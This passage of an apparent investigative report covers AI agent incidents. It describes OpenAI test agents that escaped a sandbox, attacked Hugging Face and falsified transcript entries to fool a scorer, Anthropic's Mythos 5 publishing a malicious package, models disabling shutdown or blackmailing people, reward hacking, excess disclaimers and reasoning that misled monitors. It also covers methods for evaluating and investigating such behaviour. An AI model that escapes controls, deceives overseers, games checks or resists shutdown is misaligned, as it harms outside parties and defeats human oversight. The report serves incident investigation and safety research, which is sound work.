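A second team that reanalyses the same transcripts will be working with the same gaps and errors. The developer may have overlooked some transcripts, as Anthropic did, or deleted them on schedule. In the OpenAI case, agents had also falsified some entries. Investigators can look for such problems by comparing one set of records with another, preferably one held by a different organisation.

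### What to collect, and from whom

A transcript records the work of one model, but a commercial agent usually has more parts. One model may draft a reply and another check it, with filters before and after them. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping a log for each part. If an agent emails a customer's file to a stranger, investigators can find the email in the transcript, but they need the filter's log to learn whether the filter checked it.

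| Record | Who usually has it | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, including chain of thought | The company running the model | What the agent read, wrote and did |
| Standing instructions | The deployer, or the developer for its own products | Whether anyone had told the agent not to do it |
| Filter and scaffolding logs | The deployer or the developer | Whether a safeguard failed or a tool returned an error |
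| Model version and settings | The developer, sometimes the deployer | How to rerun the agent under the same conditions |
| Change logs and training records | The developer | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Account permissions and browser settings | The user | What the agent was able to open |
| Server logs of the systems the agent reached | The affected party or the tool's provider | Whether the recorded actions took effect |

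The settings matter because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Investigators who want to rerun an incident need the exact version of the model, its temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word) and the random seed, a number that determines the random choices. They also need a copy of everything the agent read, since a web page may have changed by the time they visit it.

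Some facts are not in any of the developer's logs. An agent that operates a browser may leave only a series of screenshots, which would not show whether the user had accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Investigators would have to ask the user, who may not remember.

The instructions given to agents are easy to keep and often decisive in an investigation. OpenAI left its ExploitGym prompt out of its technical report. Wijk and colleagues reported that the prompt told agents to use only the specified flaw in each target and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were therefore breaking an explicit rule of the test. It remains unclear whether the prompt also told them to stay off the internet.

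### Retention and privacy

Anthropic's 2025 default of keeping transcripts for 30 days would be too short for many failures. Agents stopped editing the German wiki on July 2, and researchers found their pages in late August. If those had been customers' agents and the developer had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the last transcript would have been gone by August 1. A bookkeeping agent's mistakes might not surface until someone prepares the annual accounts.

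Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies store complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs further investigation. They would make the default longer in risky settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, can spend a user's money or reads about weapons. This is sensible, but if a company takes the default 30 days to decide whether a complaint has merit, the logs will be deleted before it extends the period. A complaint should automatically stop the deletion of the relevant logs.

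None of this helps with customers whose agreements prevent the developer from storing their data. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict rules on who qualifies for such agreements. A developer could also require these customers to keep their own logs. A hospital, for example, would then hold its patients' transcripts and could open them to investigators after a failure. Its copy might lack the chain of thought, which developers do not always share, but would still be much better than having no record.

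Keeping records longer increases the privacy risk, because a thief or a curious employee could read any stored conversation. Replacing names with anonymous identifiers only partly protects users, since what they write about often identifies them. Investigators can reduce the risk by reading transcripts on the developer's premises and requesting only sessions that match a stated search. But restricting access to the evidence also limits how many people can check the investigators' conclusion.

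Records of internal tests raise fewer privacy problems, but the OpenAI inquiry still lacked some of them. On July 6 OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory. It said the switch erased the messages on the board that agents had been using. But OpenAI also wrote that it had preserved the compromised server's storage the day before, so the older messages may survive there. The outside team saw none of them and had only one transcript from before the switch. It had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the attack had happened in between.

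### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board with about 150,000 entries. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts. Late on the final day, it supplied the full board, which had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The team could describe what particular agents had done but had little idea how typical those agents were.

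During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had chosen the combined set of about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the flaws that agents had exploited. This is a reasonable way to find attackers but a poor way to measure how common attacking was, because agents that didn't take part were less likely to match. With more time, the team decoded many of the files on the board, sorted the messages by type and better understood how agents had reasoned about ethics. The team was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been.

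The team also tested how much of the attack those transcripts covered. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned Hugging Face. It could match only three of the 15 to an author in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then ran the same test on around 300 messages about the attack and matched 25% of them. Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the attack, allowing for authors that the search had missed.

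OpenAI deserves credit for running a bigger test that confirmed its selection had left out most of the attack. On August 3 it had decided against collecting the wider data the team wanted because this would take substantial extra time. Nine days later it sent the team its coverage estimate and invited it to come back and analyse a more complete set. Investigators can make a much stronger case for getting more data when they can estimate how much they are missing.

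For the third visit, OpenAI searched for all ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained both the board's location and the two letters agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, bringing the team's total to about 1,300. The search rule was simple enough for anyone to repeat and didn't require anyone to judge which transcripts were relevant.

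The team could now match most messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and it revised parts of its account. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was an agent's name, usually that of the agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. The team had thought it was a stage in some large project. The team could also put the agents' projects in order and estimate what share of the board's users had joined the attack. It also found the falsified entries, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

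Even this set contained only agents that had come across the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The finding that over 90% joined the attack applies only to agents that had spent hours on the board with others who were planning it, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would attack a company if they got the chance.

### Tracing a hundred messages

Wijk and colleagues repeated their coverage test on the larger set. They drew another 100 messages from those posted between July 7 and 13, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the exact action that wrote each one. The agent found the action for 93 messages. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, and for one it found neither. Three of the unmatched messages were posted after their author's transcript ended, and two came from a stretch that was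 lost when the author's machine reset.

A different hundred messages would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 100), or about 2.6 percentage points. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for shares close to 100% than adding and subtracting two standard errors, gives a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%. The team's estimate that it had "a bit over 90%" of the activity is therefore reasonable, but the true figure could be somewhat lower.

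The team also concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity, because it had identified 99 authors out of 100. The interval runs from about 95% to nearly 100%, so "well over" is a little too strong for this sample.

Most of the missing activity probably has an innocent explanation. Using a separate method, the team estimated that machine resets had erased 3–4% of what these agents did after finding the board. But the gaps are not spread evenly, because some transcripts stop before the agent submits its answer. Partly for this reason, the team could say little about how agents tried to cheat when they submitted their answers.

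The test's main limitation was that it drew every message from one message board, so messages sent elsewhere could not be picked, however large the sample. Agents also communicated in other parts of Artifactory, on an outside file-sharing service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory, but the team did not check this figure carefully. For communication outside Artifactory, the team had only its impression from the transcripts that there was little of it.

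The test would also have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting anything. OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so the test could not have revealed whether OpenAI had removed an agent from both. The team noticed no sign that OpenAI had done this.

### Entries that the agents falsified

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. Wijk and colleagues expect the true number to be somewhat higher, because the AI search that found these cases missed several others, including one involving the agent that started the message board. In every case where agents explained the tampering in their chain of thought, they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than a human reader.

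Investigators would normally treat a transcript as a record that the person under investigation could not have written, much as an accountant treats a bank statement. They can no longer assume this with these agents, because some of the entries are closer to testimony from the agent under investigation, which has a motive to mislead.

The transcripts are still good evidence for findings that rest on many entries. A few false lines would hardly affect the conclusion that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. But to determine whether one particular agent copied a customer's database, investigators should also check the logs of the server that held it.

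The team could detect the falsifications because the same transcripts also showed the agents' preparations and their excitement, in their chains of thought, when a trial worked. A search for agents manipulating their chains of thought to fool the scorer found none. Agents that had also concealed their reasoning would have been much harder to catch.

Wijk and colleagues argue that if any agent had falsified its record on a large scale, they would expect to have seen medium-scale attempts too, but they saw only small tests. The argument is decent, but it relies on the AI searches, which had already missed some of the simple cases.

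Agents often edited or deleted the logs they could reach, but fortunately OpenAI compiled the transcripts from a different source. The message board was less well protected. Agents had obtained administrator rights over the machines that ran it by July 19, and OpenAI copied it on July 20. The team could not rule out that agents had altered much of the board, but thought it unlikely because the agents had little reason to. Developers should write logs to a machine that the agent cannot reach and keep a copy that nobody can change.

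### Using AI to read the evidence

The team used roughly $400,000 of computing, or about $300 a transcript. Much of it went on twelve searches of the full set, each for one type of behaviour, such as helping other agents, deceiving people or considering whether to alert a human. The AI agents that did the analysis wrote well over a thousand pages, which was again more than the team could read. The team did not have time to go through much of the output of three of the searches.

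The team caught some plain errors. One AI agent left out a large amount of data while making a chart, and the team took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Spot checks can catch mistakes like these if investigators have time to do enough of them.

Bias is harder to correct. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, which the team asked to review an incident involving a malicious code change, suggested that the first agent had overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the attacker's actions. A human investigator would be unlikely to accept that approval as a defence, because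 those agents were accomplices.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, had taken part in the attack, and the team worried that reading about agents colluding might make it more likely to collude again. There is no evidence that it did, but any leniency would have affected every search, so the team could not have detected it by comparing searches.

Future teams could measure the problem by giving a sample of transcripts to people and to a model from another developer, then comparing the answers. They could also add transcripts with known falsifications and count how many the model finds. Until someone does this, the most reliable numbers in the report are those that ordinary software could count, such as the entries on the message board. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part.

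### Hugging Face's own reconstruction

Hugging Face had already found another way to read this kind of evidence. Its staff first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. They analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face published this about two weeks before the METR and Redwood team started work, so the team relied on Sol even though a capable alternative existed.

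Hugging Face published its full account on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company grouped the roughly 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13 into about 6,280 clusters. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's description of how investigators recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base, then matched them with Hugging Face's own platform logs.

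The platform logs are better evidence than the records on the outside machine, because the agents had full control of that machine and could have altered them. OpenAI played no part in producing either set, and any changes the agents made to their own transcripts would not have affected Hugging Face's copy. The logs also contain facts about the agents' conduct that do not depend on their reasoning. Most of the actions failed, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud service was set to run only as a simulation.

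The accounts agree on the main events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the number of actions per day. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions, almost twice as many as any other day. Traffic on the agents' message board also peaked that day.

Files that agents left in two public repositories provide a further check. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat intelligence service listed 544 of them and retrieved 510. The uploads stopped at 01:38 UTC on July 12, which supports Wijk and colleagues' finding that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at around 01:30 that night. The team did not know why the agents stopped, and the files do not explain it.

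Investigators also have discrepancies to resolve. OpenAI wrote that on July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. Wijk and colleagues wrote that it found two working credentials. Hugging Face could presumably settle this by checking its records of which credentials were valid that day.

But a victim's logs record only part of what happened. Hugging Face wrote about "the agent", although around 700 had taken part. It inferred, without seeing any of the agents' reasoning, that their aim was to steal test solutions, and it relied on OpenAI to explain how they had got out of the sandbox. It also had a reputation to protect, so its customers might reasonably want someone else to confirm its reassuring statement that agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests.

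Its reconstruction also starts on July 9, which was probably too late. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in but saw no sign that the agents had succeeded. OpenAI mentioned in its August report that an agent had used an exposed credential on May 13 to look for a file, but the activity appeared to go further. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event and privately notified Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

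Investigators could learn much more from a victim's logs by using them for the completeness test. They would draw 100 actions at random from Hugging Face's list and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. This could reveal agents that never posted on the message board, transcripts that OpenAI had failed to supply, and actions that an agent had disguised in its own record.

The matching would take some work, because the transcripts OpenAI supplied had no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. These estimates are good enough to chart activity by the hour, but often too rough to match one command among thousands. OpenAI retrieved the exact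 times of 20 actions when the team asked, so it could probably do the same for 100.

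## Finding out why the model acted as it did

Even if OpenAI and Hugging Face matched every command in their records, they would know only what each agent did and when, and could still disagree about why. An engineer can trace a pump's failure to a cracked seal and test that explanation by watching a similar seal crack under the same pressure, but an AI model has no such part. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and investigators can't read a motive from any single number or line of code. The model also chooses its words partly at random, so it can behave badly in one run and well in the next from the same starting point. Investigators can ask the model for its reasons, but its answer may be wrong.

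The right repair depends on why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, the developer could require a person to approve deletions. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around that rule, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive controls.

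Appearances can mislead in real cases too. When testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, the model made up different results. This looked like a cover-up, but the model had apparently taken the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. In another test, models disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown. They stopped once researchers made clear that this instruction mattered more than finishing their maths problems.

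### Four kinds of failure

A software fault is the easiest cause of failure to prove. Three faults made Claude's answers worse in August 2025, and according to The Decoder they were hard to pinpoint because they produced different symptoms on different platforms. But once engineers suspect a particular fault, they can send the same requests through the faulty system and a corrected one. If only the faulty system produces garbled characters, the fault is the cause.

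After a bad model update, the developer can compare the old and new versions in a similar way. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to add too many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a saved version that lacked the behaviour, and changed the tasks. A comparison like this can narrow the cause to a few days of training. Singling out one change is harder when several were made together, as in the GPT-4o update.

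A misconfigured environment leaves evidence in settings and network logs, so investigators can usually prove that a connection was open and that the agent used it. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. Investigators can tell from the settings why the model could not leave and how it reached outside systems, but not why it broke into a stranger's server when it could have sat idle until its budget ran out.

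A harmful propensity is the hardest kind of failure to prove. An investigator might establish that a model attacks outside systems in 40 of 100 runs under stated conditions. Extending that finding to other conditions takes more experiments, and calling the model misaligned also requires evidence that it knew its developer would object. One incident can involve more than one kind of failure. Anthropic correctly identified a configuration error in July, but that did not rule out a harmful propensity in the models that took advantage of it.

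### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment is probably the most detailed published attempt to explain an AI incident. It focuses on the three cases from the July report, and its researchers began with the chain of thought.

Mythos 5's transcript covers 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package, and it succeeded around action 1,400. It kept describing what it saw as simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

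The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing each result from the transcript separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original transcript, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. It had called 72% part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased. The gap between the original model and the fresh copies is striking, but bias probably accounts for only part of it, because the original model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access and the fresh copies had not.

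Other passages are harder to excuse. In five places, Mythos 5 saw evidence that the internet was real and concluded that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was itself harmful, but the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The internal research model did run tests and used about 50,000 tokens on the problem, but still decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays.

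### Asking the model

The researchers also cut off the transcripts at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and collected the model's answers. Just after Mythos 5 had committed to the malicious package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems, but by the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none of them.

The figure later jumped to about 40%, right after the software replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary, as it does when a transcript grows too long. The summary presumably contained little new evidence, so the answers seem to have depended heavily on the text in the model's context. Mythos 5 was also twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

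When the model did admit a small risk, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Opus 4.7 claimed in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the real company. When the researchers then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that it had none. But that question strongly suggested the answer, so the concession is weak evidence of what the model had assumed during the attack. Anthropic found more generally that wording affected the replies, and that an open question such as "What's going on?" often got a different reply than a direct question about the internet did.

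### Changing the evidence

Resampling, which replays a transcript many times from a chosen point, can test an explanation without relying on the model's own account. The researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript just before it committed to the package, adding signs of a real system such as genuine security certificates. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the edit. If it had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, the edit should have made it attack less often.

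Inserting a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays the model still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

A reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that having already continued makes the model more likely to keep going.

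Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, probably because the model already knew the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining contact was reading. An explicit ban from the operator cut the share to zero. Clearer rules about permission might therefore have prevented Opus 4.7's attack, but they would have been less reliable for Mythos 5, which could stop following an instruction within a few turns.

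After 24 hours, the test environment shut down the machine that the internal research model was targeting. The researchers replayed that point with a new instruction that let the model end an impossible task without penalty, and it gave up within four turns every time. A working way to end an impossible task would be an easy precaution in any test of this kind.

These replays start partway through a transcript, so the model may simply be continuing earlier bad behaviour. Editing the transcript can also influence the result. In 5.5% of unedited replays, the internal research model backed away from the company it had recognised. Adding a neutral sentence to its reasoning, as a control, raised this to 14%, and adding a sentence asserting that the target was real raised it to 100%. The smaller increase from the neutral sentence suggests that most of the effect came from the content of the edit.

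### Looking at activations

Anthropic also examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. Another, the template lens, measures how closely activations resemble those that usually precede a given word. If both tools detected doubt that was absent from the chain of thought, the model might have been less certain than it wrote.

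There were slight signs that Mythos 5 may have doubted that its surroundings were simulated. It explicitly called them simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the autoencoder's description indicated that they were real. The template lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

However, the autoencoder's descriptions can be false. It described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was openly arguing for continuing at the time, so the description may only summarise the text. Anthropic called these results inconclusive by themselves, which seems right, since they do not establish that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth.

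### Rebuilding the scene

Three incidents are too few to measure how likely a model is to act this way, so Anthropic built imitations of them. In one, an AI auditor simulated the people and computer systems around the model, and the hacking exercise could not be solved within its stated limits. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Another set of tests used ordinary coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

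| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Anthropic emphasised that its newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did even better, although versions of both had attacked real systems. The exercise is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusual, but much weaker evidence that the models have steadily improved. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its own chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 was.

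The rebuilt exercise may mislead investigators because models can suspect that they are being tested. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its chain of thought correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of those runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

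A model's score in such a test is therefore the probability that it thinks the scene is fake, multiplied by the probability that it does harm when it thinks so. If two models each do harm in half the runs they believe to be fake, but one believes this in 80% of runs and the other in 20%, they will score 40% and 10%, although they are equally willing to do harm in a simulation. Anthropic reports that its newer models improved on both counts, which makes its comparison more convincing.

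A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its score too good or too bad. Some models may behave better because of this suspicion, but researchers have also seen Gemini models recognise a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and deliberately misbehave in that way. Even if a model does harm only when it believes nothing is real, that is little reassurance, because Mythos 5 wrote that nothing was real while it attacked real systems.

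### Searching the training record

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning. An AI classifier flagged mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. The most common form, about 42% of flagged cases, was an argument that the tests would not check for a violation.

The behavior most like the incident was much rarer. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or program was fake. Many of these cases came from computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning correctly that it was in a sandbox. A model trained mostly in simulations could plausibly learn to assume that it is always in one, but Anthropic did not prove that this happened.

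The researchers got their best causal evidence by changing a model's training. They took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more exercises in respecting limits. They then scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Anthropic's released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the added exercises reduce biased reasoning, but it does not establish that a lack of them caused it.

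Anthropic also trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that previous models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models did so. Rewarding a model for cheating can evidently produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment does not establish whether it did so in Mythos 5 or in OpenAI's agents.

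Biased reasoning alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 behaved worst in the rebuilt hacking exercise, because most of Anthropic's older models scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, with averages of about 4.5 to 5.9. Anthropic found no single root cause, and there may not be one.

### The chain of thought as testimony

Recent research suggests that what a model writes about its motives can mislead investigators. In one well-known test, models blackmail a person who is threatening to delete them, and their reasoning often mentions self-preservation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Macar and colleagues, who found that these mentions of self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. When Hopman and colleagues removed one line of the prompt that told the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its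 goals, blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have attributed the blackmail to self-preservation and missed the effect of that line.

In Anthropic's monitoring tests, access to a model's reasoning hindered detection in one case and helped in another. Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when the researchers removed it and left the actions. For the internal research model, the chain of thought was essential, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not identified the harm it was causing and described it there.

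Training can also make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. In spring 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally scored models on their chains of thought in a fraction of its training runs. This could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, so investigators should find out whether the model they are examining came from such a run.

OpenAI tries to avoid this kind of training, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be why its agents discussed their falsified commands so openly. One agent that joined the Hugging Face attack acknowledged that it was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An admission like this deserves more weight than Mythos 5's repeated assurances that everything was simulated, because those assurances also gave it reasons to continue.

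Some researchers, including Guan and colleagues, judge a chain of thought by whether a monitor can use it to predict facts about an agent's behaviour. Investigators also need it to suggest what to look for. Nobody would have thought to ask whether agents had misunderstood ExploitGym's scorer if the agents had not written about it. If models reasoned without readable text, investigators would lose such leads, even if other tools could answer yes-or-no questions about the model perfectly.

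Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Its resampling results seem a better basis for conclusions about causes, because resampling compares the same model under different conditions, so an AI grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient distorts the results less.

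### Rare behaviour and failed replications

A developer may report that it reran an incident and could not reproduce it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many runs it did. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of missing it in all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, investigators need at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) runs, which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

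| Probability per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 5.5% (the internal research model backing away) | about 55 |
| 0.025% (a model excusing bad behaviour in training as simulated) | about 12,000 |
| 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The shortest run in Anthropic's incidents lasted about ten hours. Repeating a task of that length 30,000 times would take 300,000 hours of agent time, which is feasible for a developer with many machines but not for most outsiders. Yet a failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs would happen about 100 times a day in a product that handled a million such tasks daily.

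Even if investigators see no failures in *n* runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Anthropic's imitation of the Hugging Face attack had a 38% result, with a margin of error that corresponds to about 50 runs. If each of its ordinary models was run about as many times, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, or nearly 600 of 10,000 agents attacking.

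Transcripts can make rare behaviour much easier to study. In the tests in Anthropic's July report, six of 141,006 runs led to break-ins, so someone repeating them would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another. But when researchers replayed Mythos 5's transcript from just before it chose its plan, it acted outside the sandbox in nearly half of the attempts. Researchers could therefore compare explanations with a few dozen replays, although they could not use those replays to estimate how often a model would get into that position.

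The formula assumes that runs are independent, which is often doubtful for successive stretches of a single long run. The internal research model backed away in 5.5% of replays of up to ten actions. If it had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But whatever kept it going in one stretch might also keep it going in the next, and it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

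### What outsiders can establish alone

Most of these methods require something that only the developer has, unless anyone can download the model.

| Method | What investigators need | What outsiders can do without the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Unedited transcripts | Read published ones, such as Mythos 5's |
| Asking questions and resampling | The same version of the model and, for some tests, the ability to write into its reasoning | Test public models, mostly on harmless tasks |
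| Examining activations | The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted | Study open-weight models |
| Rebuilding the scene | The model, a good description of the original setting and computing power | Build a rough copy around a public model |
| Searching the training data | The developer's training records | Almost nothing |
| Retraining with different data | Training data, saved versions of the model and a great deal of computing power | Run small experiments on open-weight models |

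Even a published transcript is of limited use for resampling. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Fable 5 and Opus 5 reacted within the first 7,000 tokens of all three transcripts it tested, so an ordinary customer replaying the Mythos 5 attack on those models would trigger them almost immediately. METR (2026) classes keys that give access to hidden chains of thought, unreleased models and models without their usual safeguards as sensitive, so a developer will want to know how outsiders would protect them.

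Researchers can do much more with an open-weight model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to add an automatic error check to some software and save its work. Old errors in the software blocked the save, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check against its instructions. It cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. When the researchers asked how someone else should handle the task, the model never recommended leaving the errors, so it had not misunderstood what to do.

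The researchers then let the model choose how thoroughly a reviewer would examine its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating, so they found laziness but no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that the model might have recognised the test.

Outsiders can also check the tests that developers rely on. Prism, a tool that Thomson built on Anthropic's coding agent, makes controlled changes to a test to see which features affect the result. It exposed a flaw in the automatic scoring of a published test called Agentic Misalignment. Anthropic depended heavily on AI graders in its assessment and could not check all their decisions by hand, so giving outsiders a sample of the graded answers would be useful.

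None of this helps much when the developer has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues had to infer the model's motives from what its agents had written. They could not test whether giving the agents a working exit, or running each agent alone, would have stopped them.

Running the transcripts on GPT-5.6 Sol would be a poor substitute because it would mainly show how Sol behaves. When Anthropic tried other models at the critical points in its transcripts, the results varied widely. Opus 5 always declined to take the next step in Mythos 5's transcript but almost never declined in the transcript from the internal research model.

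Commercial products raise the same problem, because developers regularly replace their models. Someone who discovers in December that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in March may find that the version responsible is no longer available. A developer should keep the weights, settings and scaffolding of any model involved in a serious complaint until the inquiry is over. If the company's engineers run the experiments for outside investigators, they need to hand over every output, including from runs where nothing went wrong, so that the investigators can calculate how often the failure occurs.

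## When findings meet courts and legislators

An experiment that shows how often a model fails is as useful to a lawyer suing the company as to the engineers who have to fix the model. After OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it wrote that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns harm to one user, quotes that sentence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida quotes it too.

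OpenAI was describing one short-lived update, but both plaintiffs use the sentence to describe GPT-4o in general. A company could make this harder by stating exactly which version a finding applies to. It might also decide to publish less. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief", so a cautious lawyer could easily conclude that saying nothing is safer for the company.

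On the other hand, companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. At a hearing in September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley predicted that developers would attend more closely to how they train agents if they knew they would be liable. Both effects are plausible, so it matters a lot which documents a court can see.

### What privilege protects

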